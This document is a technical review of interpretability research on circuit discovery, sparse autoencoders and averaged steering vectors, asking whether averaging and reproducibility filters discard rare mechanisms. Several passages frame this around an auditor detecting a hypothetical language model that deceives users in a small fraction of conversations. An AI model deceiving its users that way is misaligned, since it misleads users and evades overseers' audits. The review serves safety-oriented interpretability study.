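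Q is the change in the output measure between the original prompt and the altered one. When Q_model is close to zero, even a small difference between the circuit and the model produces a large unfaithfulness score, U. For example, if the model's change is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.06, U is 5. With changes of 1.0 and 0.8, U is only 0.2, even though the difference is four times as large. In the paper's data, the prompts with extreme unfaithfulness usually had a Q_model near zero, and the plain difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

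This supports their view that sample-wise variance is largely benign, but only for prompts with a small Q_model. A circuit without component A would have U = 1 on 20 prompts where the model's change is 1.0, and those failures are real. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up Q over all prompts before dividing, so that prompts with a tiny Q_model don't dominate. In the example with A, this gives a faithfulness of 0.98 despite the 20 failures. An auditor looking for rare failures should also list the plain difference for each prompt, which would show them.

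### Why the papers seem to disagree about paraphrase

Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 version of the paper by Méloux and colleagues as evidence that paraphrased prompts can produce dramatically different circuits. But in the revised 2026 version, circuits overlapped more on average when prompts were paraphrased than when they were varied in either of the other two ways.

Both results can be right, because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. Suppose every dataset is half template 1 and half template 2, and the model uses entirely different connections for each template. Circuits for single prompts from different templates then have an overlap of 0. But each averaged circuit contains the strongest connections from both templates, so two averaged circuits can have an overlap close to 1. So a stable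 averaged circuit doesn't show that the model uses a single mechanism.

The experiments also used different models and circuit sizes. Wu and colleagues found their clearest split on subject–verb agreement, the task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. The templates Wu and colleagues used for this task change the grammar of the sentence as well as the wording.

### Different circuits can do the same job

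Low overlap between circuits is weak evidence that they use different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They varied only how common the words were in the models' training data. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but a circuit's distinctive connections also helped with words from other frequency groups. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

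Their tests could detect a real difference between circuits. They trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, then switched off components to confirm that the two rules relied on different parts of the model. When they ran the same tests on these models, they found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search several times and keeping the connections found in most runs. In their copying task, this removed differences between runs that had little effect on performance. But the connections that remain could recover 99% of performance and still lack a component needed on one prompt in 100. Their test could miss that loss, because it could reliably detect only accuracy differences of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

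This weakens the conclusion Wu and colleagues draw from low overlap, since they report testing a circuit on another template for only one pair of prompts. Rai and colleagues systematically tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task worked on another, using variants of four tasks that differed in wording, complexity or the kind of names. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. The 7 pairs with no transfer are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms within one task, because one-way transfer could also mean that one circuit contains the other.

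### Grouping prompts before averaging

Rai and colleagues also tested averaging over a mixture of different tasks. Using EAP-IG on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, they combined addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. Averaging over an equal mixture merged the two mechanisms without losing either, and the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. By comparison, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition.

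With plain EAP on the same mixture, however, faithfulness on boxes fell from 0.49 for the dedicated circuit to 0.08 for the mixed one, even though boxes made up half of the prompts. The mixed circuit still shared 73% of its connections with the box circuit, so a circuit can contain much of a mechanism but lack parts it needs to work.

Rai and colleagues varied the mixture in steps of 10%. With EAP-IG on Llama, the mixed circuits stayed close to the dedicated ones at every mixture they tried. On GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the dedicated circuit's faithfulness on the name task when that task made up 30% of the data, and matched it at 40%. They didn't test any shares between 0 and 10%, so the results don't cover a mechanism used on 2% of prompts. They warn that averaging may recover such mechanisms only partially.

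To fix this, they group the prompts before averaging. They score every connection on each prompt, keep the connections that account for 99% of the total, compress each resulting pattern to 20 numbers, and cluster the prompts with k-means, a standard algorithm. They then find a separate circuit for each cluster.

Averaging within clusters of prompts could rank component A above B, even if the clusters are rough. A's average within a cluster equals the share of the cluster's prompts on which it matters, so it outranks B once that share exceeds 5%. If a cluster of 300 prompts contains all 20 on which A matters, A scores 0.067 and B scores 0.05.

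When the experiments mixed different tasks, each cluster contained prompts from only one task. For the seven pairs of variants that did not transfer in either direction, at least 87% of prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. For the other pairs, the clusters' circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. To separate variants of a single task, Rai and colleagues had to supply the number of clusters themselves, because their automatic rule produced too many clusters.

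Clustering can therefore separate some of the mechanisms that an average merges, which would help to reconcile the two papers on paraphrase. It is less clear whether clustering can find a rare mechanism. Rai and colleagues sampled their variants evenly, so even the smallest made up about 8% of its mixture. In the Llama mixture, one cluster combined questions about the first box with questions about the eighth, although the circuits for each did not transfer to the other. A group of 20 prompts in 1,000 would have less influence on k-means, which minimizes the total squared distance within clusters. Splitting a large group may reduce that distance more than isolating a small one.

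Clustering also can't help if the dataset contains no affected prompts. A behaviour that occurs in one in 12,000 conversation turns would be absent from about 95% of random samples of 600 turns, the size of Rai and colleagues' mixed datasets. Researchers would have to look deliberately for prompts that produce the behaviour. Once they had enough, they could search for a circuit on those prompts alone.

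## Do reproducible sparse-autoencoder features leave out the rare ones?

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on millions of tokens of general text, so it doesn't depend on a choice of prompts for one task, as a circuit search does. But it can still miss a rare computation, because training gives little weight to concepts that seldom occur. Researchers may then exclude rare features that the SAE did learn, if they trust only those that reappear when they retrain it with a new random seed.

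### How training chooses the features

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations f_i(x), most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each one by a learned direction d_i and adds up the results:

x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet by minimizing

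E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖]

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes most feature activations to zero. Many newer SAEs, called TopK SAEs, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each token.

Suppose a concept is present on a fraction p of tokens, and giving it its own feature would lower the loss by g on each of them. The feature would then lower the average training loss by p·g. For a concept on 1% of tokens with g = 0.1, that is 0.001. For a concept on one token in a million with g = 100, it is only 0.0001, although the feature lowers the loss a thousand times as much whenever the concept occurs. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, training favours the common one.

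*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) derives that, for concepts of equal strength, the best SAE with N features represents the N most common concepts. Strength can partly make up for rarity. Leaving out a concept that adds a length a in its own direction increases the squared error by a² each time the concept appears, so a concept 100 times rarer than another must be ten times as strong for its omission to add the same average error.

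The argument assumes that the model has more concepts than the SAE has features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, treat this as true of every language-model SAE, so they make the SAEs in their synthetic benchmark a quarter as wide as the true dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found direct signs of it in Claude 3 Sonnet, which could list all the London boroughs even though their largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them.

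*Scaling Monosemanticity* also searched for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of alive features. A feature counted as alive if it activated at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. The largest SAE had about 12 million alive features, so the threshold was about one token in 12 million. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion alive features to have the same chance.

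A feature counts as rare here if it seldom occurs in the text used to train the SAE. A model that deceives its users in one conversation in ten thousand may never do so while processing the web pages in that text. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, but they caution that knowing about lies differs from lying. An SAE could have features for stories about liars but none for the model's own deception.

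Common concepts can also take more than one feature each. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle and found that extra features kept lowering the loss by covering the circle in finer arcs. In a simulation where the loss on one very common concept kept falling slowly as features were added, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts. They don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. In the circle experiment, extra features soon stopped lowering the loss when the points also varied in distance from the centre.

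### Why two seeds disagree

The SAE loss has many local minima, and the random starting weights determine which one training reaches. Features come in no particular order, so researchers have to match them before comparing two runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the features of two SAEs one-to-one so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called a feature shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

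By this test, two SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features. The figure of about 30% mentioned earlier came from SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other SAEs. Many of those features were easy to interpret, so a single run probably misses some meaningful features.

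Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measured how agreement depends on frequency. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia 160M and compared matched pairs from separate runs:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
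| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The rarest features were the least reproducible, but less than 1% of the features were active on 2.4 or fewer tokens per million. Most of the loss of rare concepts may therefore happen before anyone checks for reproducibility.

Song and colleagues used synthetic data in which they knew the true concepts. The number of features an SAE learned for a group of concepts grew roughly as p^1.4, where p is the group's frequency, so a group one-tenth as common got about one twenty-fifth as many features. When a group had too few features, different runs covered it in different ways.

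The link between frequency and reproducibility has exceptions. Paulo and Belrose found that the most active features tended to appear in all nine runs and the least active in only one, but a significant number of unshared features were active more often than typical shared ones. Rare features can also be more robust than common ones. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compared SAE features before and after deleting weights from language models, and found that the rarest fifth survived far better than the most common fifth. The two results don't conflict, because deleting a model's weights is a different disturbance from changing an SAE's seed.

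Song and colleagues argue that researchers should make consistency a priority. A feature that appears in several runs is less likely to be an accident of a single run, and researchers can reuse its explanation. They also call for better consistency among rare features that may be critical, which is different from discarding the inconsistent ones. If a rare concept gets its own feature in 20% of runs, a rule that keeps only features found in at least 95% of a large number of runs will discard it, but a pool of the features from ten runs will include it 89% of the time.

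### Ninety-six SAEs on GPT-2

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues studied what such a rule would discard. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. They used the same billion tokens in the same order each time, so only the starting weights differed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match, meaning a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called the feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained a match, and unstable if at most 5% did.

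In one of the paper's comparisons, 52.2% of features were stable and 9.8% were unstable. In another, for the same layer and dictionary size, the figures were 44.7% and 8.0%. The unstable share fell early in training but levelled off at about 8%, even with ten billion tokens.

Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, or about one token in 560. A feature active on ten tokens in just one of ten thousand 1,000-token conversations would be active on one token in a million, about 1,800 times less often than the average unstable feature. Some unstable features may be that rare despite the average, but the study mostly compares common features with somewhat less common ones.

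The researchers then had a language model write an explanation of each feature from text that activated it. Among features whose explanations predicted their activity well, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of explanations for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responded to words beginning with "Tor", and a typical stable one to the phrase "no longer" and similar negations. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy.

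This counts against the worry about rare signals, because an auditor loses little by discarding a detector for words that begin with "Tor". But the examples came from web text, which gave GPT-2 no occasion to deceive anyone, so the experiment couldn't have found a deception feature in either group.

### What the masking test can detect

To test how much stable and unstable features mattered, Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen ones to zero. They zeroed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are less active. They measured how well the SAE still reconstructed GPT-2's activations, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when it ran on the reconstruction. Zeroing the unstable features did little harm on either measure, and much less than zeroing a quarter as many stable ones.

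Rarity alone doesn't explain the difference. At average activity, four unstable features are each active 0.18% of the time, or 0.72% in total, compared with 0.44% for one stable feature. The masking therefore removed more activations from the unstable group but did less damage, so each activation of an unstable feature mattered less on average.

However, both measures average over tokens, and one of them, reconstruction error, is also what the SAE was trained to reduce. A feature with a small p·g will usually score low on such a test, whatever it does on the few tokens where it is active. If removing a feature raised the prediction loss by 5, a very large amount, on ten tokens in a million, the average loss would rise by only 0.00005, which would be hard to distinguish from zero. The test shows that typical unstable features have little effect, but it can't rule out that some of them have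 large effects on a few tokens.

### Information without a matching feature

A concept can be missing from the list of matched features and still be present in the reconstruction. Suppose one SAE covers a plane with three feature directions 120 degrees apart, and another uses the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. Each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match. Both SAEs can still reconstruct every point in the plane by adding positive multiples of their directions.

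Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of something similar in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted well for the unstable features of another. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable features in one SAE worked almost as well on another. They then built a synthetic model with 80 concepts pointing in general directions and 20 that lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run.

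Templeton and colleagues point out that an SAE without a feature for New York City can still represent the city by combining features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". Someone reading the list of features wouldn't find New York City, but a probe trained on the reconstruction might detect it.

This is only partly reassuring for rare deception. The unstable features in GPT-2 spread over the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions, so knowing that a signal lies among them doesn't narrow the search much. Training a probe also requires labelled examples of the behaviour, and SAEs are attractive partly because they might reveal a behaviour nobody has labelled. Gerasimov and colleagues add that their synthetic model shows how instability can arise, but doesn't prove that all unstable features in real models arise this way.

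### A dictionary of stable features

They also pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each remaining feature reappeared. They then started a new SAE from the 16,384 most reproducible features and trained it briefly on about two million tokens. Its reconstruction was nearly as good as a standard SAE's. An SAE built from the least reproducible features did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same brief training.

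| Benchmark score (higher is better) | Standard SAE | Built from stable features |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Predicting activity from explanations | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a misleading cue | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Changing one class without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The rebuilt SAE was slightly better at detecting and explaining concepts and slightly worse on both tests that delete features. Gerasimov and colleagues did not test whether it kept rare concepts. During brief training, some of its features shifted towards directions that seldom recur, which suggests such directions help with reconstruction.

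This tradeoff is worthwhile for most uses, because it gives researchers a dependable set of features for a model with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. An auditor could use the same dictionary but also keep the rest of the pool, which contains the features that appeared in few runs. Most of those would be word fragments, and the auditor would need another test to find any that matter.

There is little evidence on safety-related features in particular. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, reports that seven of 22 such features from Anthropic's one-million-feature SAE reappeared in some form in the 34-million-feature one. The count was one person's informal tally, and it compared SAEs of different sizes instead of different seeds. Features often split as the dictionary grows. Templeton and colleagues describe a single San Francisco feature in the smallest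 SAE that became eleven narrower ones in the largest, so some of the 15 missing features may have been present in a form that was hard to recognize.

### Penalizing large weights

Researchers can also change how they train an SAE so that separate runs agree more. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared size of the encoder and decoder weights:

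λ_w (‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

They tested it on TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, with three seeds. The share of alive features that all but matched across seeds, by Paulo and Belrose's criterion, rose from under 2% to about 35%. (Here "alive" means that a feature's encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.1.)

But the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the features. In the SAE used for steering, only 1,699 of 16,384 remained alive. Under 2% of 16,384 is fewer than 330 features, and 35% of 1,699 is about 600, so the number of reproducible features rose much less than the percentage did.

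Jedryszek and Crook then sampled 300 alive features from each SAE and used each feature's direction as a steering vector. A language model judged whether the output's relation to the feature's concept had changed. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it. The second figure excludes 115 of the 300 features because they had no valid explanation to judge against. Counting all 115 as failures would lower the rate to 8.0%.

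At these rates, trying each alive feature once would succeed about 1,040 times without the penalty and about 140 times with it, though many of the 1,040 might be near-duplicates. The penalized SAE better suits someone who wants a short list of features that work, but it covers less for someone searching for an unknown mechanism.

Jedryszek and Crook didn't test whether the eliminated features were rare. Under the p·g argument, rare features would be at a disadvantage because the penalty applies to a feature's weights at every training step, while the feature reduces reconstruction error only when its concept occurs. A feature survives only if p·g exceeds the penalty on its weights. Ridge regression similarly shrinks the coefficients of rare inputs most. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they haven't compared the result with an ordinary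 SAE of that size.

SAEs can be made more stable without eliminating features. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) requires the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1. On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, this made separate runs more similar, improved reconstruction and reduced the share of dead features to nearly zero, from about 20% in some ordinary SAEs. The paper doesn't report results for rare features either.

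They also warn that agreement between runs can be an artefact. According to their related-work section, archetypal SAEs had seemed stable because their runs shared the same starting point.

Choosing an SAE design involves a similar trade-off. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, 0.3% of features were unstable in an SAE that used the older penalty on activations, compared with 9.8% in a TopK SAE with about as many active features. But the older design left 16.7% of the variance in GPT-2's activations unexplained, while TopK left 10.8%. The extra unexplained variance could include rare concepts, common ones or noise, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

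### Adding training data

More data makes features more reproducible without removing any. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and used Paulo and Belrose's matching test to compare them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that sets the number of active features per batch of tokens instead of per token.

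| Training tokens | Features matched, BatchTopK | Features matched, older design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that the features would reappear. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test steering the way Jedryszek and Crook did. In related tests, which change one attribute of the output or delete the features behind a misleading cue, extra data didn't consistently improve results.

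Their main results don't separate rare features from common ones. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about five times in the smallest dataset and 500 times in the largest, so more data should help an SAE learn its direction. But more data of the same kind doesn't change p or g. If the dictionary is already full of concepts that improve the objective more, extra data makes the choice of features more consistent but still leaves out the rare concept, so it reduces estimator noise without reducing bias.

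Changing the SAE's training data can change p. Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing activations that were as far apart as possible, instead of sampling them at random. This favoured unusually large activations and produced features that were easier to explain in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was somewhat worse. They didn't check whether this method recovered rare concepts.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) takes this approach further by training specialized SAEs on a single subject area, where a concept that is rare in general text may be common. It also gives more weight during training to examples with high loss, so that common concepts dominate less. An auditor could do the same with conversations in which deception seems likely, but would first have to guess which conversations those are. If a concept occurs on one token in ten million of general text but one in ten thousand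 of the chosen text, its p·g rises a thousandfold, and an SAE of ordinary size might give it a feature.

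## What does an averaged steering vector leave out?

An SAE learns its directions without labels, but researchers compute a steering vector by averaging over labelled examples of a behaviour. The average keeps what the examples share and loses most of what only a few of them contain.

### From pairs of answers to a vector

One standard test question offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. To build a vector for short-sightedness, researchers run the model on the question followed by the letter of the impatient answer, then again with the letter of the patient one. They record the activations at that letter in one layer, a⁺ for the impatient answer and a⁻ for the patient one. Over N such pairs, the steering vector is

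v = (1/N) Σ (a_i⁺ − a_i⁻)

When the model answers new questions, they add αv to the activation h at that layer. A positive multiplier α should make the model more short-sighted, and a negative one should make it less so.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that no other single vector does better, on average, at moving a⁻ to a⁺. If d is the difference a⁺ − a⁻ for a random pair, any vector w has a mean squared error of

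E‖d − w‖² = E‖d − v‖² + ‖v − w‖²

Choosing w = v makes the last term zero. The remaining term is the disagreement among the pairs, which no single vector can reduce. Im and Li point out that the guarantee holds on average, not for every example.

### How much of each difference survives

Suppose every difference d_i has length 1, and the average cosine between two different pairs' differences is c. The squared length of their mean is

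‖v‖² = (1/N²) Σ Σ d_i · d_j = 1/N + (1 − 1/N)c

For large N this is close to c, so the vector's length is about √c, which is 0.5 when c is 0.25 and 0.1 when c is 0.01. The average cosine between the differences and v also equals ‖v‖, so a short vector means that the differences are, on average, poorly aligned with it.

An averaged steering vector can be long and still nearly omit the direction of a minority of the examples. Suppose 95 activation differences of length 1 point one way and 5 more share a direction at right angles to it. Their mean has a component of 0.95 in the majority direction and 0.05 in the minority direction. Its length is 0.951, so its cosine is 0.999 with the majority direction and 0.05 with the minority direction. Moving an activation one full step in the minority direction would take a multiplier of 20, which would also move it 19 steps in the majority direction.

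Collecting 10,000 pairs in the same proportions would give the same vector. Using equal numbers from both groups would raise the vector's cosine with the minority's direction to 0.71, but researchers can balance the groups only if they know there are two.

### A positive average over mixed effects

Early studies of steering mostly reported average effects. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual inputs across 40 multiple-choice datasets and two main models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they subtracted the model's logit (raw score) for the other answer from its logit for the answer that shows the behaviour. They measured how steeply this difference rose as the steering vector's multiplier increased from −1.5 to 1.5.

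In every dataset, the slope was negative for some inputs, so the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on them. In several datasets, this happened for almost half of the inputs. The slopes in the less steerable datasets often formed two clusters, and in some cases one cluster was negative.

Tan and colleagues found that answer labels accounted for part of the clustering in steering effects, so two clusters don't necessarily indicate two mechanisms. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was labelled A and others when it was labelled B, even though the training pairs were balanced between the options. There was a similar difference between "Yes" and "No". The labels explained much of the variance in some datasets and little in others. For behaviours that hardly responded to steering, Tan and colleagues suggest poor data, a nonlinear representation, or several behaviours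 grouped under one name, but they did not test which explanation was right.

A steering vector's effect also depends on which answer the model preferred before steering. Im and Li looked separately at questions where Llama already preferred the desired answer. The mean-difference vector gave the best results over all questions, but on these it lowered the probability of the desired answer for all seven behaviours tested, by 7 to 53 percentage points. Im and Li explain that the vector is fitted to move undesired answers towards desired ones, and nothing in the fitting preserves answers that were already desired.

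*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a related reversal in Gemma 3 4B. A fixed vector built to favour correct answers gave the larger boost to whichever answers started out more probable, even when those were incorrect. Inputs can therefore move the wrong way for systematic reasons, without measurement noise or a rare mechanism.

### Agreement among the training pairs

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) examines why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. The researchers built and tested vectors for 36 of these datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 training pairs and 500 test questions for each. They tried seven types of training prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or five worked examples.

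Every prompt type had a positive average effect, but 29–43% of test samples moved in the opposite direction. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. No prompt type was clearly best.

Steering worked well for behaviours whose training differences pointed in similar directions. A higher average cosine between the differences and the steering vector was associated with larger effects and fewer samples moving the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis that extends the same experiments, shows directly that the differences partly cancel when averaged. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If the differences within a dataset were equally long, these ratios would imply an average pairwise cosine of about 0.25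 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.06 for the least steerable.

Even the best of these datasets would then have an average cosine with the vector of only about 0.5. The example of 95 and 5 has an average cosine of 0.95, so it would look far more coherent than any of them, even though the vector misses its minority almost completely. A low average cosine is a useful warning of widespread disagreement, but a researcher has to look at the individual cosines to find a small group near zero.

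Pairs can also disagree widely even when their mean is estimated precisely. With an average pairwise cosine of 0.06, a vector averaged from 250 random pairs would still have a cosine of about 0.97 with the vector from an unlimited number. Braun's measurements are consistent with this. For most datasets, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with one from 500. Averaging had removed nearly all of the sampling noise, yet steering still moved roughly a third of the test samples the wrong way.

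The comparison of prompt types shows even more clearly that a more stable vector need not steer better. Adding instructions or worked examples made the training differences more consistent, and with some of these prompts ten pairs were enough to produce a vector close to the final one, but the resulting vectors steered no better. This may be partly because Braun tested all the vectors on plain-format questions, which could favour vectors trained in that format.

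Steering vectors for the same behaviour, derived from different prompt types, had pairwise cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. They tended to succeed on the same datasets but not on the same questions. For some pairs of prompt types, the effects on individual questions were negatively correlated, so one vector may steer the model the wrong way on a question where another steers it the right way.

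All of this evidence is correlational. Braun suggests that agreement and successful steering may both result from the model representing a behaviour along one consistent direction, but no one can yet test this by directly changing how consistent that representation is.

### Separation between the two answers

Braun's other predictor is how well the activations for the two answers separate along the steering vector. After projecting them onto it, the separation is

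d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

A high d′ means that the two groups are far apart relative to their spread. It predicted both larger effects and fewer reversals.

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used d′ to choose which layer to steer for five behaviours in three newer models. On multiple-choice questions, trying only the three layers with the highest d′ recovered a median of 97% of the improvement from a full search of 22 layers. For free-form answers, the medians were 90–100%. Predicting whether steering would succeed on a single input was much harder. An activation's position along the vector helped predict this in multiple-choice datasets with high d′, but gave inconsistent results in free-form text.

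*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) is compatible with this result, even though it found no meaningful relationship between separation and steering quality across 50 behaviours. It measured separation as the size of the mean difference, without dividing by the spread, and large individual differences can average to a long vector even when they point in different directions.

### Do variance and clusters explain the failures?

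If several mechanisms produced one behaviour, the training differences might form clusters, and their average would describe no cluster well. Braun concludes that neither large variance nor complex distributions with several peaks explain why some behaviours are unreliable to steer. In all 36 datasets, the distribution of the differences' lengths had roughly one peak, and relative to their mean, the lengths varied about as much in steerable datasets as in unsteerable ones.

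This evidence concerns only the lengths of the differences, so it doesn't rule out separate groups. In the example of 95 and 5, every difference has length 1, so a plot of lengths would show a single sharp peak even though there are two groups. The same would be true of two groups pointing in opposite directions. Braun's explanation is that the directions differ, which could also be the case if they form clusters.

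Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, argue that such clusters matter. They group the activations for each side of a contrast with k-means, match clusters across the two sides, and compute a separate shift for each match. They steer each new input with a weighted mixture of these shifts, where the weights depend mainly on which clusters the input is near. They report better control than with a single vector, including over image style. They also report less toxic text without a loss of fluency or performance on other tasks.

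A better result with several shifts suggests that a single average discards something useful. It doesn't prove that the model has several mechanisms, because a more flexible method can also fit a single curved representation better. K-means probably wouldn't isolate a group as small as 5%, for the same reason as in circuit discovery. None of these steering studies planted a minority mechanism to see whether averaging lost it, so the example shows that averaging can lose one but not how often this happens.

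### The mean against the direction of highest variance

If the mean hides disagreement, one alternative is to steer along the first principal component of the differences, the direction in which they vary most. Im and Li compared the mean, this component and the weights of a classifier trained to tell the two kinds of answer apart, all in Llama 2 7B Chat. The table gives accuracy after steering for four of the seven behaviours.

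| Behaviour | Mean difference | First principal component | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting changes to its goals | 90% | 68% | 82% |
| Refusal | 90% | 64% | 80% |
| Self-awareness | 80% | 32% | 36% |
| Wealth seeking | 62% | 56% | 54% |

The mean had the highest accuracy for all seven behaviours. Im and Li plotted the activations for the behaviour in the first row and found that the desired and undesired answers differed in a direction nearly at right angles to the principal component, so the direction of highest variance was a poor guide to that behaviour.

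Vector length may explain some of the gap. Im and Li scaled the principal component to length 1 and allowed multipliers only up to 3, whereas the mean difference kept its natural length. But Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which principal components gave almost the same direction as the mean. The findings may differ because of whether the mean was subtracted before the analysis. Subtracting it removes the shift that all pairs share, while leaving it in can make that shift the largest component.

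The example of 95 and 5 shows why variance is sometimes informative. Once the mean is subtracted, all the variance lies along the line between the two groups' directions, and this line has an absolute cosine of 0.71 with the minority direction. But the variance is only 0.095. If differences in topic or length between the pairs added a variance of 0.1 in some unrelated direction, the first principal component would point there instead.

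*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tries to separate the two by looking for directions that vary a lot within the target concept and little within the others. This would reduce the influence of topic if topic varied equally within all the concepts, but irrelevant variation found only in the target's examples would remain.

### What a weak average effect can show

An average effect of 0.05, where 1 is a large effect, is consistent with very different results on individual inputs:

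| Effect of the vector | Average | Share moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| +0.05 on every input | 0.05 | 0% |
| +1 on 5% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 0.05 | 0% |
| +1 on 52.5% of inputs, −1 on 47.5% | 0.05 | 47.5% |

The average rules out a large effect in the same direction on most inputs. If no effect is negative, the average also means that at most 5% of inputs can have an effect of 1 or more, but this limit doesn't hold when effects can have either sign.

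These limits apply to one vector, at one layer and over one range of multipliers. They don't show that the model lacks a mechanism for the behaviour, because averaging may have removed the relevant direction when the researchers built the vector. The vector averaged over the 95/5 mix would still have a weak effect when tested only on minority inputs, even if the minority inputs' own direction steered them perfectly.

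Steering can also fail when the relevant information is present in a model's activations. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied medical errors that could be detected in the activations but not corrected with a fixed vector. A probe's confidence about a case was uncorrelated with the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002). About 88% of the signal separating the two groups was shared with computation the model needed for the task, and erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions that detect a concept well but reliably suppress it when added.

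*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a more sceptical reading. In 30–90% of its failed prompts, depending on the group of concepts, the activation lay on the negative side of the steering direction. The paper takes this to mean that the model did not encode the concept for that prompt. That may often be true, but the model could also have encoded it in a direction that the average left out. A vector built only from prompts similar to the failed one would help distinguish these explanations, if there were enough of them to keep its noise low.

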